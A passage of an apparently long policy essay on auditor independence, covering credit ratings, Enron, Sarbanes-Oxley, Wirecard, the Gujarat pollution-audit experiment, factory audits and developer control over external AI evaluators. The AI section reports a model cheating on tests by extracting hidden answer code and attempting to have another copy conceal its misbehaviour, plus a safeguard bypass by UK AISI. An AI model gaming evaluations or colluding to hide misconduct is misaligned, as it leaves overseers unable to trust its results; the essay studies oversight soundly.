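After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a government body, rather than the bank, choose the agency that gave each new mortgage security or similar product its initial rating. The bank would still need a rating but couldn't reward a generous agency with more work. In the honesty condition, assigning agencies this way lowers q, the added chance of losing business after an adverse verdict, without needing anyone new to pay.

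The Senate passed the proposal in May 2010, but the final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required a study first. After the study, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was to adopt the Senate's system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better (U.S. Code, 2010).

A December 2012 report by SEC staff compared assignment with two alternatives, according to the law firm Orrick's summary. These were changing an existing programme under SEC rules and paying agencies in ways that reward accuracy. The staff recommended a roundtable on these options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described this as a call for more research before any decision. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never adopted the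 system. Opponents did not have to show that assignment would fail, because keeping it under study was enough to prevent its adoption. As a result, there is no evidence from ratings on whether assignment works.

### Enron's two bills

Rating agencies had failed publicly before the mortgage crisis. Enron, an American energy trading company, and WorldCom, a telephone company, kept high credit ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010). Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both companies, had also approved the false accounts they published.

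Enron kept debts and losses off its books by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001, it corrected its accounts for the previous four years, which removed almost $600 million of reported profit. It went bankrupt the next month. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it challenged the accounts. Andersen kept Enron as a client after partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to do so. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year.

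DeAngelo's argument implies that Andersen should have been very hard to corrupt. It audited more than 2,000 public companies, and Enron accounted for $52 million of its roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue, well under 1%. Andersen stood to lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one client. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the partner in charge had far more to lose than the firm did if Enron left. After one of Andersen's own technical experts objected to Enron's accounting, Andersen responded to Enron's complaints by removing him from work on the account.

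Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached. Clients were already leaving when a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but this came too late to save the firm. Andersen lost about as much from exposure as an auditor can, yet the risk of that loss had not kept its Houston office honest. Its collapse also left only four very large audit firms, which makes a threat to close another one less credible.

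It is unclear how much the $27 million in consulting fees contributed to this. A 2002 study by Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the size of auditors' consulting fees and their willingness to warn that a struggling client might go out of business. The audit fee may be enough of a temptation by itself, or consulting fees may matter only in a few extreme cases that such a comparison would miss.

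### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

American accounting firms largely reviewed each other's work until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects auditors, sets audit standards and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. It gets its money mainly from compulsory fees on those companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

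Inspectors make annual visits to firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and visit smaller ones at least once every three years. They review the working papers from some of a firm's audits to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. The published report describes serious gaps without naming the client. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

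The Act also banned auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. Auditors could still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approved. The Act made this committee, made up of board members independent of management, responsible for hiring, paying and supervising the auditor. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. If a company's chief executive or finance chief took part in its audit while working for the audit firm, the firm can't audit the company for a year.

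The company still pays for its audit, but Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from the managers whose accounts are being examined to directors with less reason to hide a problem. It also added an inspector whose income doesn't depend on the audit firm.

### What the rules missed at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days. EY, one of the four remaining large audit firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to Wirecard, but by then European law had comparable rules on public oversight of auditors, partner rotation and consulting.

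Much of the missing money was supposedly in accounts at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that for about three years EY did not ask the bank directly whether the money was there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank directly is a basic audit step. Rules about fees and terms of office can give an auditor fewer reasons to avoid such a step, but somebody still has to notice when an auditor skips it. From outside, it is hard to say whether EY skipped it to please the client, out of carelessness, or because of trust built up over the years.

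Journalists and investors who bet against the shares were the first to seriously challenge Wirecard's accounts. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded in 2019 by temporarily banning such bets and filing a criminal complaint against reporters. Wirecard's supervisory board then hired another audit firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's revenue. Wirecard had paid for that investigation too, but KPMG had a narrower question to answer and no earlier opinions of its own to defend. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

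### Do inspections and rotation work?

There is fairly good evidence that public inspections improve audits. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways, but this is a much better test than comparing American audits before and after 2002, when many things about them changed at once.

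Inspectors still find that auditors have not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion on some point, in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures aren't representative of all audits, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it can still be correct. Inspections work best when auditors can't predict which audits will be chosen, but firms have tried to cheat. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, learned from them which of its audits would be inspected, and improved the files in advance. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

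An inspector also needs political protection. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision, but in July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

Rotation of whole audit firms has a weaker record. Its supporters expect a new firm to look at the accounts with fresh eyes, and the old firm to be more careful because a successor will soon see its work. Opponents reply that an auditor knows a client least at the start. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms for decades. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that new firms there charged less at first and then raised their fees, and that the quality of accounts was lower in the early years after a change. The fee pattern is close to the low-balling that DeAngelo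 described. Rotation reduces the future profit an auditor has at stake with a client, but it also loses some of what the auditor has learned.

Changing only the audit partner loses less knowledge than changing the whole firm. In a 2014 study of Chinese audits, Clive Lennox and colleagues found that auditors made companies correct their draft accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. This supports both halves of the argument for rotation, since the departing partner became stricter before being replaced. The European Union now requires many companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years, with some extensions. The United States requires only partner rotation. The PCAOB considered requiring firm rotation too, but dropped the idea after the House voted in 2013 to forbid it.

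### What these remedies depended on

A PCAOB inspector can fault an auditor for not checking with the company's bank, because the profession agrees that auditors should. Companies also prepare their accounts under common rules, so two competent auditors can argue about the same figure. Rating agencies use scales similar enough for Jiang and colleagues to compare S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bond. AI evaluators have no such shared scale. If one evaluator called a model safe enough and another didn't, an outsider could seldom tell whether they disagreed about the model or had tested different things.

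Auditors and rating agencies also have many clients, so an inspector can sample a firm's work, a regulator can punish one firm while others take over its clients, and researchers have enough cases to measure a rule's effects. But even large samples can contain few of the events that matter most. Becker and Milbourn's default test used 18,651 yearly observations of companies, of which only about 1%, or roughly 190, were followed by default within three years. A similar study of frontier AI would have to start with the six companies that told the White House in 2026 that they would each hire an external auditor.

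Finally, errors in accounts and ratings tend to come out. A company that has invented its cash eventually can't pay its bills, and a borrower either repays or defaults. Companies that find serious errors in old accounts must publish corrections, known as restatements, so readers can see which earlier audit opinions were wrong. This can take years, and Enron's investors learned too late. But regulators and researchers can use the accumulated record to judge auditors and the rules they work under. AI developers, by contrast, have no general duty to publish a correction when an earlier safety claim turns out to be false, and if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, there is no event like a default to expose the error.

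## What happened with factories, products and pollution?

While it can take years for a default to show that a credit rating was wrong, a second inspector can measure a factory's pollution again within days. Studies of pollution audits can therefore compare what auditors reported with what the second inspector measured at the same chimney or drain.

### Gujarat's client-pays system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, because government inspections weren't working. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

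Gujarat's scheme already had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could revoke a firm's certification for inaccurate reports, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting market. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. At the prices plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

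### What the experiment changed

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
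| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Fixed at $900 in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this type, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned the top rate.

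Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. These visits showed how accurate the old system was.

### False passes and actual emissions

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and droplets in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant passes and the result doesn't look suspiciously clean.

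Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported 85% of readings as within the limits, when only 56% were. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported too many particulate readings as just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the share of readings it reported as within the limits was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence of an incentive failure, because incompetent firms or firms with poor instruments would have made the same mistakes at both kinds of plant.

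About six months after the last audits, the researchers had emissions measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes this in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrank by nearly half when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

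The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator's use of penalties probably explains this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate audits therefore made the worst polluters likely to be penalized, but made little difference to the other plants. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better reports might not have reduced pollution at all.

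### Which reform did the work?

Raji and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for paying auditors from a common fund, but the fund was only one of several changes. In the honesty condition, random assignment and central payment reduced q, the added chance of losing a client after an adverse report, and back-checks raised p, the chance of exposure. The fee also nearly doubled. Every plant in the treatment group got all of these changes, so comparing the treatment and control groups can't show how much each one contributed.

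Testing every combination of four reforms would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few for reliable results. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the reforms would work alone. Plants that could still choose their auditors could pick lenient ones, even if a central fund paid the fees. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would still have to skip some. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or accept a bribe from the plant.

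The study offers weaker evidence on some parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But the bonus started at all these plants at the same time, so another change that January could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges back-checked one of their clients among those plants. Extra income alone does not seem to have made auditors honest, since firms that earned the higher fee at some plants continued to report falsely at others.

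These results look more hopeful than the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which pay made little difference to bias. But Moore's participants were making judgements that they seem to have believed. The auditors in Gujarat were taking instrument readings, or claiming to, and must often have known that a number was false. Incentives can stop people from making up a measurement more easily than they can correct an honest but biased judgement. An AI evaluator both records test results and judges whether they are worrying, so a similar package might improve the recording more than the judging.

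### From experiment to law

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, adds that academic auditors are supposed to recheck the work. It attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions. Courts were already supervising pollution control, and even the plants and the auditors agreed that the old system had failed.

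Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, but these figures rest on several strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

India introduced national rules on environmental audits in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random and bars them from checking companies in which they have a financial interest. But the rules leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets companies commission audits themselves. If companies can use those audits to show that they comply with the law, they may be able to avoid random assignment.

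Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chair of Bihar's board, pointed out that auditors can report violations but the authorities still have to act on them.

### Who pays for factory audits

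Big clothing, toy and electronics brands buy from thousands of factories they don't own. Many send auditors to check that these suppliers follow a code of conduct on issues like child labour, wages and fire safety. These checks are called social audits, and either the brand or the factory pays for them.

Short, Toffel and Hugill studied 16,795 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). One large auditing company carried them out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

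| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |

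Who paid had about as large an effect as four training courses. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before, and a graduate degree made no clear difference. The results for repeat visits support rotating individual auditors. Auditors found only 0.2 more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

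Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they couldn't tell how many violations each team missed. More recorded violations probably mean a more thorough audit, but they could also mean that a team was too strict. The study also didn't randomize who would pay. Brands nearly always decided this, and the researchers found no sign in their interviews that the decision depended on how well a factory was doing.

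An 8% drop in recorded violations is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One possible reason is that the factories had less power over their auditors, even when they paid them. The brand usually decided which factories to audit, and the auditing company presumably wanted to keep the brand's business, whereas a plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor. If this explanation is right, stopping assessed companies from choosing their auditors matters more than stopping them from paying for the audits.

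Factories have more influence over audits when they both choose and pay the auditor. Human Rights Watch describes cases in which suppliers did both. Auditors said they had been asked to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and share them orally or by separate email. A brand that read only the report would not have known about those findings.

Short and Toffel also reviewed research on auditors in finance, government programmes and supply chains. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Harvard Business School's summary of their review, reports that auditors tend to be more lenient when the company they inspect pays them directly, when they have known it for a long time, and when they can sell it other services. Poor training and more competition are also associated with leniency. The finding on other services is less settled than the summary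 implies, since DeFond and colleagues found no such link for consulting fees.

### Drivers who choose their inspector

Some of the best evidence on competition comes from car inspections. Many American states require regular emissions tests, which drivers in New York can get at thousands of private garages. In a 2013 study, Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's car, which helps explain why they were lenient.

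The researchers found that new garages used leniency to win customers. Rules limited what garages could charge for a test, which made it hard to compete on price, and an easy pass was one of the few other things they could offer. Competitors were not placed at random, so busy areas may differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But garages lost customers they failed, which fits the explanation well.

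The study also exposes a weakness in DeAngelo's argument, which depends on clients leaving an auditor they catch cheating. A driver with an old car may instead look for a garage that cheats. Duflo and colleagues say that a reputation for leniency also helped auditors get hired in Gujarat. Having many clients makes an auditor more honest only if those clients need other people to believe its reports.

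### A certificate three weeks old

Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, on 20 August 2012. On 11 September a fire there killed up to 260 workers, according to The News International's *Baldia factory fire victims movement for safety of workers goes on*. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows, both of which Short and colleagues call clear violations of the standard. A Karachi court ruled in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, but a safe factory needs usable exits whatever the cause of a fire.

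The Italian certifier RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when RINA audited it, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* instead places the inspectors' visit in August. If RINA is right, the conditions it certified lasted only weeks. A manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again the next day, but barred windows are harder to hide.

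Others relied on the assessors' work. The German retailer KiK, which bought from the factory, said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited it four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems remained. After the fire, the owners' lawyer used the SA8000 certificate in their defence, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. An accreditation body supervised RINA and reviewed the case with it after the fire. Representatives of the victims complained about RINA to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2018, but the complaint is an allegation, and the process can't establish legal liability.

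### Checking the file instead of the implant

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, and a criminal court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

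The German firm TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. Notified bodies are assessors that EU member states designate to check products under EU law, and the EU's AI Act also uses them for some AI systems. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. It never had an implant tested and never looked at the company's business records. Mas's records of silicone purchases might have revealed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it and that it did what the law required.

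In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely accepted that view of the law. It ruled in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to investigate if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to suspect PIP.

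French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent, so patients in two countries received different rulings on the same assessor and implants.

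TÜV Rheinland's checks could miss the fraud even if its staff were honest and weren't protecting a client, because PIP controlled the documents and knew when visitors were coming. EU rules on medical devices have since changed, and now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to manufacturers like PIP at least once every five years and to test samples of some products.

### Pressure to sign at Brumadinho

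On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German firm separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

Engineers compare the strength of a dam with the forces pushing on it. TÜV SÜD calculated a ratio of 1.09 for one of the main dangers, wet waste suddenly behaving like a liquid. That was a margin of 9%, but outside experts advising Vale had recommended at least 30%. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer, Makoto Namba, wrote that the dam seemed likely to fail the test and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. Namba told police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that he took this as a threat to the firm's contract.

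Prosecutors allege that another engineering firm, Tractebel, had refused to declare the dam stable and that Vale then gave the work to TÜV SÜD. If so, Vale shopped for a favorable opinion, and the public didn't see the rejection. In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. The American SEC separately accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent stability declarations, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. Both companies have denied wrongdoing, and neither the charges nor the settlement proves that commercial pressure decided the result.

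In November 2019, Brazil's mining regulator concluded that Vale had failed to report warning signs at the dam, and that the regulator could have taken precautions if it had known about them. The regulator had been relying on Vale's reports and on declarations from engineers Vale had hired.

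## What do developers control when outsiders test a model?

Evaluators often test an AI model before its release, when only the developer can give them access. They therefore depend on the developer, much as Brazil's mining regulator depended on Vale. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and its summary of 26 June describes what OpenAI provided and what rights OpenAI kept.

### Choosing the evaluator and writing the contract

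A developer first decides whether to invite outside evaluators, and which ones. Evaluators specialise, so this choice largely determines what they test for. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes half the time. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for hacking ability. A developer whose model was worryingly good at biology could invite a software specialist and get an honest, reassuring report that didn't cover biology. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this with GPT-5, since its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outsiders tested the model in all four areas.

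METR signed a non-disclosure agreement before testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators, which it calls illustrative, so METR's own terms may differ. Under the published terms, an evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model still unreleased when the evaluator wants to publish. If OpenAI cancelled a release after a bad test result, the evaluator might therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell the public why. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the warning would probably be out of date.

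Evaluators add secrecy of their own. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. This protects developers from leaks, but it also means an evaluation can start and end without outsiders knowing. Readers then can't tell whether a published report is the only one, which makes opinion shopping possible.

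### Scope, model version and time

A developer can prevent outsiders from answering some questions, without forbidding them to ask, by offering a pre-release test instead of an internal investigation. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it focused mainly on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It paid less attention to alignment, meaning whether the model tries to do what its developers intend. METR also warned that a pre-release test can't establish whether training is teaching models to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

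Developers sometimes supply the test questions too. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the protections on GPT-5.5, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A developer could unintentionally make such a list too easy by including only attacks its own staff had thought of. In this case, the institute still found a method that got past the protections on every request. Apollo's later dispute with OpenAI over scope concerned a much larger restriction.

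Developers control which version of a model outsiders test, and the version matters as much as the questions. Safety restrictions can hide what a model can do, but tests without them don't show what an ordinary user could get it to do. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. An evaluator also needs to know that the model stays the same throughout the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers have updated models halfway through evaluations, and that overloaded services have switched to weaker versions without notice. The evaluator may then report results in good faith for a system that nobody will use.

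A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after mistakes. The score depends too on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, the model may read and write. In one set of UK AISI hacking tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that limits an evaluator's free usage can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI instead asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding harness, so that a weak set-up doesn't lead them to underestimate the models. That should make safety tests stricter, though it may also make OpenAI's models look better than their rivals.

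*Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model and often get only days. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its latest models just days, compared with months for earlier ones. Suppose a team has a 5% chance each day of finding a particular flaw. Its chance of finding the flaw is 64% in 20 days, but only 23% in five. If the developer cuts the test from 20 days to five, the team will probably miss the flaw even if it works just as hard and reports everything it sees.

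### What the evaluator can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes with them. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, internal documents, and versions of the model without safety restrictions.

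Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outputs alone can't support a thorough audit. An evaluator who sees only outputs and finds no dangerous behaviour can't tell whether the model is safe or the tests missed a request that would trigger it. With white-box access, which includes the model's internals, the evaluator can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to cause a failure, or train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Company documents can help the evaluator decide where to look. White-box access is useful only to a team with the skills and time to use it, and the methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature.

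METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and to OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It still couldn't measure the model's time horizon reliably, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
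|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out the attempts where it happened | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who takes it for a purely independent measurement will trust it too much.

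OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, since more serious misbehaviour would probably have come to light too. That reasoning depends on OpenAI having shared a fair selection of incidents.

Outside assessors may come to depend even more on facts from developers. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing evidence that others have collected. Shlegeris expects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will need to generate only a small part of the relevant facts, while the developer reports the rest. Analysing evidence and testing models also take different skills, so a good testing team may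 not be the right one to judge a developer's whole safety argument.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show readers how thorough an audit was. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's protections were terrible.

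| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a system, written reasoning, a limited set of internal documents, a few key staff | Undisclosed models, differences between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
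| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models, any process or decision, all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware, tamper-evident records and facilities at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

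The cost estimates are very uncertain. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. When the paper came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was the best anyone had achieved. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol roughly fits AAL-1, since it covered one system and METR had to accept many of OpenAI's statements.

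Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-3, the auditor's money must come from a source other than the audited company, while AAL-1 mainly requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. The independence rules are therefore least strict where auditors rely most on what the developer tells them. Stricter rules at AAL-1 might leave too few qualified auditors, but readers should treat a reassuring AAL-1 report with particular caution.

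### Who can change the report

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

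An earlier METR report shows what this kind of review can remove. METR's Lucas Sato listed cuts including details of a checklist about OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato considered the review reasonable and said none of the cuts affected the conclusions, but they did remove some of the material readers would need to check those conclusions themselves.

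METR had more freedom in a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether these agents could start running without the company's knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned such redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

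A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Outsiders therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Even if none did, the option to leave gave each participant bargaining power.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. A careful evaluator might leave out such claims about any company. But if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, the report as a whole would be too favorable, even if every sentence in it were true.

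Publishing the history of a review can make the developer's influence on it easier to see. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers can see which criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic revised its report and judge whether the revisions answered them.

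### Paying in money and paying in access

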